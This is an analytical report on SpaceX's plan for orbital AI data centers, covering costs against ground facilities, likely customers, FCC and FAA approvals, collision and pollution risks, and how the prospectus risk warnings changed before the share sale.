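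Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum estimates that, before chips, a data center costs about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. Burke still thinks the case for orbit is improving, because Nvidia's next systems may push the price of a ground data center toward $100 per watt, according to The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026). This argument is weak if the increase comes from the computers. An operator in orbit would need the same computers, so orbit would still cost $58 more per watt, even though the ratio between the two prices would shrink. More expensive chips would also make each failure in orbit more costly.

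Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, gave the earliest date, telling a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that falling launch costs could bring orbital and ground computing to a cost crossover around 2027, according to *SpaceX再签AI算力大单、CFO称年底ARR有望冲千亿美元，明年首发太空算力卫星* (李, 2026). Musk has made a similar prediction. SpaceX had not flown any Starship upper stage twice by early December, so it looks very unlikely to reach ten or more flights per ship, with satellites in mass production, within about a year. Johnsen may have meant the cost of adding one more satellite once the factories and launch sites exist, which would be lower than the full cost.

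### Speed instead of price

SpaceX could sell computing from orbit even if it cost more than computing on the ground, provided customers could not get enough on the ground. Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the chip company Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX needs only to be faster than builders on Earth, not cheaper.

Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* bases its case for orbital data centers on the difficulty of getting permission to build on the ground. It accepts that building on the ground is cheaper and easier if all else is equal, but towns can refuse data centers, and many are doing so. If demand keeps growing, companies could run out of places to build. By mid-2025, local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects, according to an industry tracker cited by Forethought. SpaceX needs approval from only a few national agencies for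 a whole fleet of satellites. In November 2026 the US government cleared it to launch up to a million, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026).

Nishball and colleagues calculate that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or about $4,500 per kilowatt for each year gained. At today's launch cost, orbit is about $32,000 per kilowatt more expensive than the ground, so the satellites would have to start work seven years sooner to make up the difference. Forethought estimates that launching on a Starship that flies only once would cost $475 per kilogram, which would reduce the required head start to two years. If SpaceX reused only the boosters, launch would cost about $230 per kilogram and nine months would be enough.

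A new data center in northern Virginia waits roughly seven years for a grid connection, according to Nishball and colleagues. Few companies with the money to build satellites would wait that long, because they can install gas turbines or other generators on site, as SpaceX did in Memphis. Power from such equipment costs 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6 cents for grid power. Over five years, the difference adds about $2,600 to $5,800 per kilowatt, including cooling. On-site generation is still a much cheaper way to avoid the wait than launching satellites on today's rockets.

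Orbital data centers are most competitive against these off-grid sites. If a ground operator pays 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, the break-even launch cost rises from $85 to between $200 and $340 per kilogram. Forethought reaches a similar threshold of about $250 by comparing only the power supplies. SpaceX might reach these launch costs before it can reuse ships many times, provided it can build the satellites as cheaply as the calculation assumes. On-site power may also become harder to get, because turbine makers have long waiting lists and air permits can delay projects.

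For now, however, chips are in shorter supply than data center space. Nishball and colleagues expect tens of gigawatts of spare data center capacity over the next few years because factories cannot make AI processors fast enough to fill it. In what they call the "Elon Musk scenario", additions of data center capacity on the ground peak in 2028, then stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing, so most new chips can only go into orbit.

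Forethought suggests that SpaceX might have reason to start orbital computing even at a loss. A fully reusable Starship would give it several years as the only provider of cheap heavy launches, which it could use to refine its satellites and build up suppliers. The strategy could make sense for SpaceX, but shareholders would be paying for an advantage that has value only if orbital computing later becomes profitable.

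### Who would buy computing in orbit

Orbit is best suited to processing data that satellites collect. *Orbital Data Centers* finds that this can be profitable even when general computing is not, because a satellite that analyzes its own images has less to send to the ground. BCG gives disaster response and tracking space debris as examples. This market is small and could not absorb even one gigawatt of new capacity a year for long.

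BCG also expects governments to pay extra for processing health, tax or defense data without sending it through foreign networks. A country with its own satellites would benefit more from this than one renting from SpaceX, which is subject to US law. AI companies might value security too. Forethought argues that a model would be harder to steal from a computer that nobody can physically reach, although an enemy could destroy a satellite more easily than a guarded building.

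A large fleet would need a much broader market. BCG's main candidate is work that can wait, such as translating documents, generating video or reviewing contracts overnight. It estimates that such tasks will make up 40 to 45 percent of the AI data center market by 2030. Stratechery points to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person waiting for each answer. In total, BCG expects orbital data centers to take 10 to 15 percent of the market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year, despite their higher cost.

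BCG excludes interactive assistants because of the delay in sending data through space, but that may be too strict. Nishball and colleagues put the delay at 30 to 80 milliseconds each way when a signal passes through several satellites, and a chatbot often takes longer than that to start answering. For most written conversations, price and reliability would matter more than the delay.

Computing work that can tolerate delay could run in orbit, but it could also run almost anywhere on Earth, including places with cheap power and few neighbors. Its tolerance for delay therefore gives customers no reason to pay more to run it in orbit. Most of the market BCG describes depends on a shortage of ground capacity, or on a price advantage for orbit that BCG does not expect.

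Customers pay high prices for scarce computing today. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors on the ground, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $11.50 per processor per hour. Anthropic pays about $5.30, for a mix that includes older chips. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a processor in orbit costs $10.91 an hour, so today's orbital computing might just break even at Google's price. The same chip costs only $2.49 an hour on the ground, so SpaceX would still earn far more there as long as it has room for more processors.

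SpaceX has several large customers for its ground capacity. In September 2026 it announced another contract, worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1, with a customer it did not name, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). That brought the deals to a total of $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). Nearly all of them let either side leave after a few months, as 李 reports. Johnsen explained that SpaceX wants to be able to take back capacity for its own AI products.

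As of early December 2026, no customer had publicly committed to buying computing capacity in orbit. The closest thing to a commitment is in SpaceX's May announcement of its deal with Anthropic, where Anthropic "expressed interest in partnering to develop multiple gigawatts of orbital AI compute capacity", according to xAI. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes the two companies as exploring the idea. An expression of interest sets no price, quantity or date, and Anthropic loses nothing if SpaceX never launches the satellites.

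SpaceX could be its own first customer by running its Grok models in orbit. That would let it test the satellites without persuading anyone else to rely on them, but it would not show what an outside customer would pay. A contract in which an outside customer commits to a minimum payment for orbital capacity would be much stronger evidence of demand, especially if that customer could have bought the same computing on the ground.

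## Licenses, collisions and pollution

SpaceX can sell computing from orbit only if governments let it launch the satellites and keep them there. In a risk factor on space licenses, it lists the approvals that up to one million satellites would need. These come from more than one body and cover radio frequencies, debris mitigation, satellite tracking and coordination, and clearance under international rules.

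| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator | Which frequencies the satellites may use, how many may fly and how high, and how SpaceX must dispose of them |
| FAA | Whether Starship may launch and return |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency | How countries share frequencies and orbits; it does not license satellites itself |
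| Foreign regulators | Whether SpaceX may exchange radio signals with the ground in their countries |

Nobody directs traffic in orbit. The US Space Force tracks objects and warns of close approaches, and the operators then decide which satellite moves.

Foreign approvals matter mainly because the AI satellites will send their results to the ground through Starlink. SpaceX warns that a country may require a local partner or equipment within its borders, or refuse a license. A refusal would shrink the market for orbital computing, but SpaceX could still serve customers elsewhere. SpaceX also warns that ITU decisions could reduce the frequencies it can use. The AI satellites are less exposed to this than Starlink because they communicate mainly by laser.

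### The FCC application

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, two months before the date on its confidential draft. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the proposal to public comment five days later. SpaceX wanted to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. As a backup to the lasers, the satellites would use radio in the Ka-band, a range of frequencies common in satellite internet.

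The company also asked the FCC to waive several rules. The FCC normally considers competing applications for the same frequencies together in a "processing round". SpaceX argued that it could skip this step because its satellites would accept interference from others and cause none, and so could not keep anyone else out of the band. Operators must also usually launch half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files FCC Plan*. MeriTalk reported that SpaceX asked for an exemption from those deadlines and from the surety bond, which is money an operator forfeits if it does not build what it promised. These requirements discourage companies from reserving frequencies and orbits they will never use, and SpaceX had given no deployment schedule.

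Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application, citing the risks of debris and collisions, interference with other satellites, and harm to astronomy. Amazon and Viasat had commercial reasons to object because they compete with Starlink, but the astronomers did not. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, dated March 16, 2026, presented the satellites as a way to meet "surging demand" for AI computing with abundant sunlight and cooling by radiation.

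On November 25, the FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The approved orbits reach 1,002 kilometers, about half the maximum altitude SpaceX requested. SpaceX may use its radio links only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, and must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* adds that SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed from service.

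SpaceX still has deadlines, but they are much longer and match the ITU's schedule for large constellations. The last column below assumes 1.5 metric tons per satellite and 100 tons per flight, and excludes replacement satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average Starship flights a year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 750 |
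| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 3,750 |

SpaceX intends to start before 2033, which would let it spread the early launches over more years. But the smaller version of its plan, at 10 gigawatts a year, would still miss the 2038 deadline. That fleet would level off at about 333,000 AI1s if each satellite lasts five years, or 467,000 if each lasts seven. Under the FCC's usual rules, an operator that misses such a deadline can keep the satellites it has in orbit but can't add more. That would do little harm to a company that had already reached the fleet size it could sustain.

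Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) describes the license as an upper limit, not a launch plan. The FCC accepted SpaceX's commitments on debris but did not consider whether the satellites could be cooled or could make money. Grantham-Philips's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) quotes Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and author, calling the idea of a million orbiting data centers "a fantasy".

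### What the FCC left open

The FCC deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of old satellites orbiting above 600 kilometers by moving them into other orbits, including orbits around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The agency found the information insufficient, and SpaceX must apply again before it launches any satellite that would rely on these methods.

The agency had been more cautious about these altitudes in January. It approved 7,500 more Starlinks but deferred a decision on another 14,988, which SpaceX planned to fly above 600 kilometers, according to SatNews (2026). Ten months later, it approved a far larger constellation that can use those altitudes.

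According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the FCC treated effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction. It relied on its October 2026 decision that satellite operations do not trigger an environmental review because they take place outside US territory. The FAA must still assess the effects of launches. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can take astronomy into account.

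Borlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy*, modeled 560,000 satellites in low orbit. In their model, satellite trails crossed about 40 percent of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and 96 percent of those from three other space telescopes.

*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the approval. The environmental law group Earthjustice has accused the FCC of ignoring environmental effects, according to *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). FCC staff issued the order, so opponents can ask the agency's commissioners to review it and then go to court. Precedent favors SpaceX, since a federal appeals court rejected an environmental challenge to an earlier Starlink license in 2024. However, that license covered only 7,500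 satellites, and the court did not rule on the FCC's new argument about US territory.

### Licensing Starship's flights

SpaceX needed an FAA waiver to bring Starship's upper stage back to its launch site. The tower in Texas caught an upper stage in November 2026, so the FAA must have permitted at least that return. SpaceX tells investors that returning upper stages fly over populated land for extended periods, and that a breakup on the way down could drop debris on people.

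The FAA generally limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 for each launch, and applies the same limit to each re-entry. If every flight were at both limits, 1,000 flights a year would cause an average of about one death or serious injury every five years, and 10,000 flights would cause about two a year. Actual flights may be much safer than the limit, but a risk that regulators accept for a few test flights could become unacceptable at those rates.

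Environmental approvals are a tighter constraint for now. Federal reviews completed by early 2026 cover up to 25 Starship launches a year in Texas and 120 at two sites in Florida. If these 145 flights carried nothing else, they could launch about 1.5 gigawatts of computing a year, based on SpaceX's planning figures. The smaller version of the plan needs about seven times as many flights, so it also needs new reviews, new sites or both.

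SpaceX also warns that the FAA may stop flights after a mishap until it is satisfied that public safety is not at risk. After flight 12, that took 52 days. At 1,000 flights a year, one mishap in every 100 flights would lead to ten investigations a year. Ten 52-day halts would total 520 days, so SpaceX would need far fewer mishaps or much shorter halts to fly that often.

Shorter halts are realistic for a rocket with a long flight record. In August 2024, the FAA let Falcon 9 return to flight two days after a booster toppled on landing, while the investigation was still open. SpaceX can hope for similar treatment once Starship's failures are rare and well understood.

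The company also warns that growing traffic could strain the FAA's resources and slow its licensing. One license can cover many flights, so the FAA's workload does not have to grow in proportion to launches. Changes to the rocket, new launch sites and investigations take up more staff time, however. SpaceX expects a lot of all three, and it cannot add FAA staff to handle them.

### Why collision risk rises so quickly

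About 16,000 satellites now orbit the Earth, up from roughly 5,000 in 2019, according to *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 11,000 of them belong to SpaceX.

A collision takes two objects, so the risk depends on the number of pairs. A group of *n* objects contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Today's 16,000 satellites form about 128 million pairs. Adding a million more would multiply the number of satellites by about 64 and the number of pairs by about 4,000, to 516 billion.

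Most of those pairs could never meet, because their orbits do not cross. SpaceX plans to use a range of altitudes to keep satellites apart, and it can steer them. But room is still limited. An orbit 750 kilometers up is about 44,700 kilometers long. Smith reports that the FCC approved six combinations of altitude and inclination. If SpaceX put a sixth of its million satellites into one ring for each combination, neighboring satellites would be only 270 meters apart, less than four times the width of an AI1. Each group would therefore need many rings.

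The popularity of the dawn-dusk orbit adds to the danger. Satellites can travel around it in either direction. If two companies chose the same altitude but opposite directions, their satellites would pass each other nearly head-on, at about 15 kilometers a second. Nine companies plan orbital data centers, and the FCC is still reviewing other applications.

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the AI satellites are 70 to 75 meters across. That makes them a larger target than current Starlinks for fragments too small to track. The European Space Agency (ESA) estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter were in orbit.

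Starlink satellites made about 300,000 maneuvers to avoid collisions in 2025, or some 33 per satellite. At that rate, a million satellites would make about one maneuver every second. The rate could be much higher, because each satellite would have more neighbors. Software can handle this many maneuvers as long as the satellites respond. If 1 percent of them could no longer steer, SpaceX would have 10,000 uncontrolled satellites in orbit, nearly as many as its whole fleet today.

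### How one breakup leads to others

By a common rule of thumb, an impact shatters a satellite if it delivers at least 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. For a 1.5-metric-ton AI1, that is 60 million joules, the energy of a 1.2-kilogram fragment moving at 10 kilometers a second. A broken satellite can produce many fragments that heavy. The 2009 collision between an American Iridium satellite and a defunct Russian one left about 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

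Each fragment can hit another satellite and create more fragments. If collisions produce fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them, debris keeps accumulating, a process known as Kessler syndrome. Altitude largely determines how long debris stays in orbit. Thin air drags most debris down from 500 kilometers within years, but debris at 1,000 kilometers can stay up for centuries. The FCC did not approve orbits up to 2,000 kilometers, which removed the part of the plan where any debris would last longest.

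*Critical number of spacecraft in low Earth orbit* (Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler, 2025) calculates how many intact objects each altitude can hold before debris grows without limit. It finds that there were already too many at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 kilometers, almost exactly the range the FCC approved for SpaceX. The debris would grow over decades or centuries, so satellites could keep operating there for a long time. ESA similarly warns that debris would keep increasing even if launches stopped.

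A loss of control could cause a collision much sooner. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele et al., 2025) estimated how soon a serious collision would become likely if all satellites stopped maneuvering, for example during a severe solar storm. It would have taken days in 2025, compared with months in 2018, before the large constellations. The estimate measures how much satellites depend on maneuvering and does not predict that they will lose the ability to do it.

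In its risk factor on collisions, SpaceX attributes the danger largely to other operators. It says the risk can rise if operators "fail to adhere to responsible space safety" and coordination practices, and that not all of them are as rigorous as SpaceX. This is partly true. SpaceX keeps Starlink satellites low enough that dead ones fall out of orbit within years, and it shares its satellites' positions with other operators, while some others share little.

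The explanation fits today's orbits better than the planned ones. If SpaceX added a million satellites and nobody else added any, it would own more than 99 percent of all satellites, and about 99 percent of all possible pairs would consist of two SpaceX satellites. A faulty software update or a shared design flaw would then be a greater danger than a careless competitor. SpaceX comes closer to admitting this in a different risk factor about interruptions to its infrastructure. It warns that a cyberattack that disabled many of its satellites could start a "cascading collision event" and make its licensed orbits, and possibly others, unusable for a long time.

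### Who would pay for debris

SpaceX tells investors about a "burgeoning effort" to make satellite operators liable for debris, including under rules similar to a US law on toxic waste, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation and Liability Act of 1980. That law, often called Superfund, imposes strict liability, which means a company may have to pay to clean up contamination even if it took every reasonable precaution.

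Under current space law, set by a 1972 treaty, the country that launched an object must pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but it must pay for damage to another satellite only if the country or the object's operator was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when nobody can tell which satellite an untracked fragment came from. Strict liability for damage in orbit would remove the need to prove fault. SpaceX rarely insures its satellites, so it would probably have to cover most claims itself.

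National penalties have been small. The FCC imposed its first fine over space debris in 2023, when the television company Dish paid $150,000 for leaving an old satellite too low. A fine that size would not affect SpaceX's plans, but losing a license would, and SpaceX also lists that as a possible penalty.

*Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) gives an idea of what stricter rules could cost. It calculates the annual fee that would make operators account for the collision risk they impose on others. The fee reaches about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. For an AI1 with a five-year life, that comes to about $7,800 per kilowatt, nearly as much as the $8,480 that everything except the chips would cost with cheap launches. The study assumed different satellites and a much smaller fleet, so the figure is only a rough guide.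 But even a tenth of that fee would exceed the difference between orbit and ground in the cost comparison at $100 per kilogram.

### Soot from rockets

SpaceX warns that concern about rocket emissions in the upper atmosphere could lead to new regulation. Soot, or black carbon, is one of the main worries. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometers up, can remain for years. There it absorbs sunlight, warms the surrounding air and changes the winds and chemical reactions that control the ozone layer.

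*The Climate and Ozone Impacts of Black Carbon Emissions From Global Rocket Launches* (Christopher Maloney and colleagues, 2022) modeled the effects of 10,000 metric tons of rocket soot a year, about ten times the level at the time. In the simulations, parts of the stratosphere warmed by roughly 0.5 to 2°C, and the ozone layer thinned over the Northern Hemisphere.

Starship's contribution is uncertain because researchers have few measurements from large methane engines in flight. Methane should produce less soot than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but Starship uses so much propellant that even a small share turning into soot matters. At 5,000 tons per flight, 1,000 flights a year would burn 5 million tons of propellant. If 0.2 percent of that became soot, Starship would emit the 10,000 tons in the model. At 10,000 flights a year, 0.02 percent would be enough. Some of the soot would stay in the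 lower atmosphere, however.

Laura Revell and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, modeled 2,040 launches a year by various rockets and found that average ozone fell by about 0.3 percent. Much of the loss came from chlorine in solid-fuel boosters, which Starship does not use. The result is a poor guide to Starship's effect on ozone and probably overstates the loss from the same number of Starship flights.

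### Metal from burned-up satellites

The prospectus passage on the upper atmosphere mentions launches but not satellites burning up on re-entry. Scientists have already measured metal left in the atmosphere by re-entering spacecraft. Daniel Murphy and colleagues (2023) sampled the stratosphere from high-altitude aircraft for *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*. About 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft, in proportions that matched spacecraft alloys. *Measurement of a lithium plume from the uncontrolled re-entry of a Falcon 9 rocket*, by Robin Wing and colleagues (2026), reports a tenfold rise in lithium about 96 kilometers up, hours after the rocket's upper stage burned up, and traces the lithium to that stage.

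These measurements show that the metal is present, but scientists rely on models to estimate its effects. *Potential Ozone Depletion From Satellite Demise During Atmospheric Reentry in the Era of Mega-Constellations* (José Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide particles when it burns up on reentry. Such particles can help chlorine destroy ozone. They may take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, so damage could appear long after the satellites burn up.

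Maloney and colleagues returned to the subject in *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase in Satellite Reentry Frequency* (2025). They modeled satellite reentries releasing 10,000 metric tons of aluminum oxide a year, which they thought possible by 2040 with some 60,000 satellites in low orbit. In the simulations, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by as much as 1.5°C, and the winds around the South Pole weakened.

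SpaceX's plan would exceed that amount. At 10 gigawatts a year, about 100,000 tons of satellites would burn up annually once the first ones reached the end of their lives. Ferreira and colleagues' ratio implies that 12 percent of that mass would become aluminum oxide, or 12,000 tons a year. A million AI1s replaced every five years would leave 36,000 tons a year, and launching the full 100 gigawatts a year would leave 120,000. The AI satellites may contain less aluminum than the ratio assumes, but they may also weigh more than 1.5 tons. Cleaner engines could solve the soot problem, but the amount of metal pollution depends on the satellites' mass and how often SpaceX replaces them.

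This makes the FCC's deferred decision on disposal more important. Parking old satellites in higher orbits would keep their metal out of the atmosphere but leave tens of thousands more dead satellites in space every year. Sending them into orbit around the Sun would avoid both problems, but with thrusters like those on current Starlinks, a satellite 800 kilometers up would need about a quarter of its mass as propellant to escape the Earth's gravity. That is roughly 390 kilograms for a 1.5-ton AI1, which is already hard to keep within its weight limit.

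## How the warnings changed before the share sale

SpaceX's confidential draft of March 30 mentioned up to one million satellites and listed the same kinds of approval as the June version. Before setting the terms of the sale, SpaceX revised other warnings about orbital computing more heavily. It added conditions the plan must meet but dropped an admission that orbital computing had no market.

| Subject | Draft, March 30 | Amendment No. 2, June 3 | Effect |
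|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Unproven technologies" | Also technologies "that do not exist" | Stronger |
| Starship | Needs reusability, without stating how much | AI satellites at scale need full reusability | More specific |
| Chips | No mention of a shortage for orbital computing | Orbital computing needs far more chips than SpaceX can get | More specific |
| Market | Markets for orbital AI compute do not exist today | Orbital AI compute is no longer among the missing markets | Softer |
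| Viability heading | Covers orbital AI compute | Covers orbital AI compute "at scale" | Narrower |
| Space environment | Hardware could malfunction or fail | Almost the same words | None |
| Licenses | Up to one million satellites | Up to one million satellites | None |

SpaceX produced three versions between these two: a second confidential draft on May 7, the public S-1 on May 20 and Amendment No. 1 on June 1. By May 20 it had reworded some of the headings that Reuters quoted in April. It added the conditions on reuse and chips sometime between March 30 and June 3.

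### New conditions for the plan

Starship comes first among the risk factors in both versions, under nearly the same heading. Under the June text, recovering Starship's boosters would not be enough for a large fleet of AI satellites. In the draft, SpaceX had written that its growth required "the successful development and operation of reusable launch vehicles". Falcon 9 is already partly reusable, so an investor could have concluded from that wording that recovering the boosters would be enough.

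SpaceX also became more specific about what could go wrong with the rocket. The draft lists supply chains, manufacturing difficulties, launch pads and propellant plants as possible causes of delay, which could apply to almost any new rocket. In June, SpaceX expanded the list to include the parts of Starship that have caused the most trouble: heat shields that must survive repeated re-entries and engines that crews must refurbish quickly.

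The new passage is milder in one respect, because it allows for launching early AI satellites without full reusability. The draft does not include this option, so investors learned in June that a first fleet could fly sooner than the draft implied.

The chip warning added an obstacle unrelated to rockets. Even if Starship flew every day, SpaceX could launch only as many AI satellites as it had processors for.

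The reference to technologies "that do not exist" is harder to interpret, because the same heading covers orbital computing and industry on the Moon and beyond. The new wording probably applies more to the Moon than to the first AI satellites. Nobody has built a lunar satellite factory or an electromagnetic launcher to send its products into space. Solar arrays, radiators, laser links and AI processors all exist, although nobody has combined them at the size and weight SpaceX needs.

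### Softer wording about the market

The draft gave one of the plainest warnings about the plan when it said that markets for orbital AI compute did not exist. In the June text, SpaceX left orbital computing off its list of markets that did not exist, although orbital computing still had no committed customers.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since customers buy computing and many may not care where the processors are. On that view, an orbital data center is a new way to supply an existing market, as a wind farm is for electricity. Anthropic had also expressed interest in orbital capacity in May, after SpaceX wrote the first draft.

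But the uncertainty described in the draft is real, because customers have yet to show how large a discount they would want for computing from orbit. SpaceX could have given investors both facts by keeping the warning and adding that one AI company had shown interest.

The June text still includes a warning about weak demand for AI, but that warning concerns total demand for computing. An investor would not learn from it that nobody had yet agreed to buy computing from orbit.

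Adding "at scale" to the viability heading makes a smaller difference. The heading alone no longer covers the possibility that even a small fleet could fail commercially, but the text below it does. There, SpaceX writes that its plans "have not yet been proven at commercial scale, or at all". The change matters mainly to people who see only the headings, as newspaper readers did in April.

The phrase "at scale" also appears in the warnings about reuse and chips. Without a number, investors could not tell whether those warnings were about a first fleet of 100 megawatts or the full target of 100 gigawatts a year, which would take a thousand times as many flights and processors.

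### Changes to the evidence

SpaceX also removed a cost figure for its data centers on the ground. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That was about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to the research firm PitchBook, which reviewed the draft. Processors alone cost roughly $32 million per megawatt, so the figure cannot include them and probably covers the buildings and their power and cooling equipment.

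Morningstar treats the figure as good news for SpaceX because it implies that the company can build data centers very cheaply. But it also weakens the case for orbital computing. The earlier cost comparison assumed $13.5 million per megawatt for a ground facility. At $2.7 million, five years of computing on the ground costs $4,560 per kilowatt before chips, down from $8,160. The same computing in orbit would cost about $6,200 even if launch were free.

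That calculation assumes grid power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while SpaceX relies heavily on gas turbines.

| Cost of building on the ground, per megawatt | Break-even launch cost with grid power at 6 cents | Break-even launch cost with on-site power at 11–17 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $13.5 million (industry) | $85 per kg | $200–340 per kg |
| $2.7 million (deleted figure) | None; orbit costs more even if launch is free | $44–180 per kg |

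SpaceX's skill at building on the ground therefore makes its satellites harder to justify. The company may have removed the figure for the ordinary reason that it would have revealed SpaceX's building costs to competitors and customers. But the figure would have helped investors judge whether orbit could ever be cheaper for SpaceX itself.

SpaceX also gave investors more detail about its sources. In the first draft, it named 35 organizations as sources of market and industry data but did not identify their reports. In the second, it listed 41 sources, nearly all with titles and dates, and added that it had not commissioned any of them.

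One entry in the first draft's list named only the World Economic Forum, so investors could not tell that whoever wrote the source had a commercial interest in data centers in space. The second list identifies it as an article by Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, about the benefits of such data centers.

The second list also includes a 2018 NASA paper on launch costs, which put the average between 1970 and 2000 at about $18,500 per kilogram. If SpaceX used that figure as the "historical average" it aims to cut by at least 99 percent, its target is $185 per kilogram or less. A launch cost of $185 would be about twice the $85 at which a data center in orbit breaks even with an industry-standard site on grid power.

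### Warnings that stayed the same

The wording of the warning about the space environment hardly changed. In the draft excerpt that Reuters published, SpaceX described "a wide and unique range of space-related risks" to its orbital data centers. It had operated Starlink satellites for seven years by then and knew most of these hazards well, so it had little reason to revise the passage within two months.

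SpaceX also kept the conclusion that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". None of the softer wording elsewhere reversed that.

The regulatory warnings changed little in substance. The March draft already covered the waiver for returning Starship to its launch site, the strain on the FAA's resources and possible scrutiny under competition law.

### The SEC's comments

SEC staff sent SpaceX their first comments on April 24, according to *Post-mortem*, an analysis of the correspondence by two writers on corporate disclosure (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026). Reuters had published its excerpts three days earlier, so the warnings that became public in April were SpaceX's own wording, written before the staff had commented on the draft.

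The first letter contained 56 comments. The accounting firm Deloitte found an average of 22 and a maximum of 45 in a sample of 50 recent IPOs. Some large companies have received more than SpaceX, including Alibaba, which received 86 in 2014. SpaceX combines rockets, satellite internet, AI and a social network, so the letter's length alone does not suggest that the staff found the draft unusually poor.

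The SEC's review took four rounds, and the agency released the letters on July 13. Usvyatsky and McKenna had compared the first draft with the public S-1 in May, before they could see the letters. They later found that staff comments had prompted changes in several of the areas they had identified, including the risk factors and the useful lives of equipment.

SEC pressure is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the new detail. SEC staff often ask companies to replace general warnings with specific ones, and the condition on full reusability is that kind of change. But SpaceX's risk factors cover dozens of subjects, from satellites to harmful content on X, so evidence that SEC comments changed some of them does not show that the staff asked about orbital computing. The reasons for the changes to the orbital computing warnings remain unknown.

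The comments about useful life are the most relevant to orbital data centers, because SpaceX warns that its satellites will wear out before the computers they carry. But useful life sets the depreciation rate for all of a company's equipment, including rockets and ground data centers, so the comments could have been entirely about those.

SpaceX had other reasons to revise the text. The second draft was the first to name the banks leading the sale, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Investors can sue these banks over a misleading prospectus, so the banks have a reason to ask for fuller warnings. Press coverage in April had also shown which passages would attract attention. Either reason could explain the additions, but not why SpaceX removed the statement about the missing market.

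### After the share sale

A final prospectus mainly adds the price and other terms of the sale to the last preliminary version, and SpaceX had already filled in the main terms by June 3.

Investors who lose money can sue over false or incomplete statements in the version of the filing in force when the shares were sold. SpaceX's shares closed at $125.33 on August 4, about 7 percent below the IPO price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They were back above $135 by mid-November.

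Since June, events have overtaken parts of several warnings.

| Warning in June | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starship has yet to deliver payloads to orbit | It has delivered 52 working satellites |
| The FAA may not allow Starship to return to its launch site | One ship has returned to the tower in Texas |
| Regulators may not approve the satellites | The FCC has approved up to one million, with conditions |
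| Nobody else has operated AI computers in orbit | Already wrong in June; Google has since run its own AI chips there |
| AI satellites at scale need full reusability | Still unmet; no ship has flown twice |
| Chips for orbital computing are scarce | Still true; SpaceX has an understanding with Nvidia, not a long-term contract |

The warnings about launch and licensing have become outdated fastest, because SpaceX has made the most progress in those areas. The conditions it added before the sale still apply. The fact behind the sentence it removed is also still true, since no outside customer has publicly committed to buying computing in orbit.

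A listed company must report material changes to its risk factors in its quarterly reports, but it doesn't have to restate them all. SpaceX's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, must include a full risk section that again covers orbital computing. That deadline is a few months before the first launch of the Nvidia computer, if the launch stays on schedule.

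## Musk's public claims compared with the warnings

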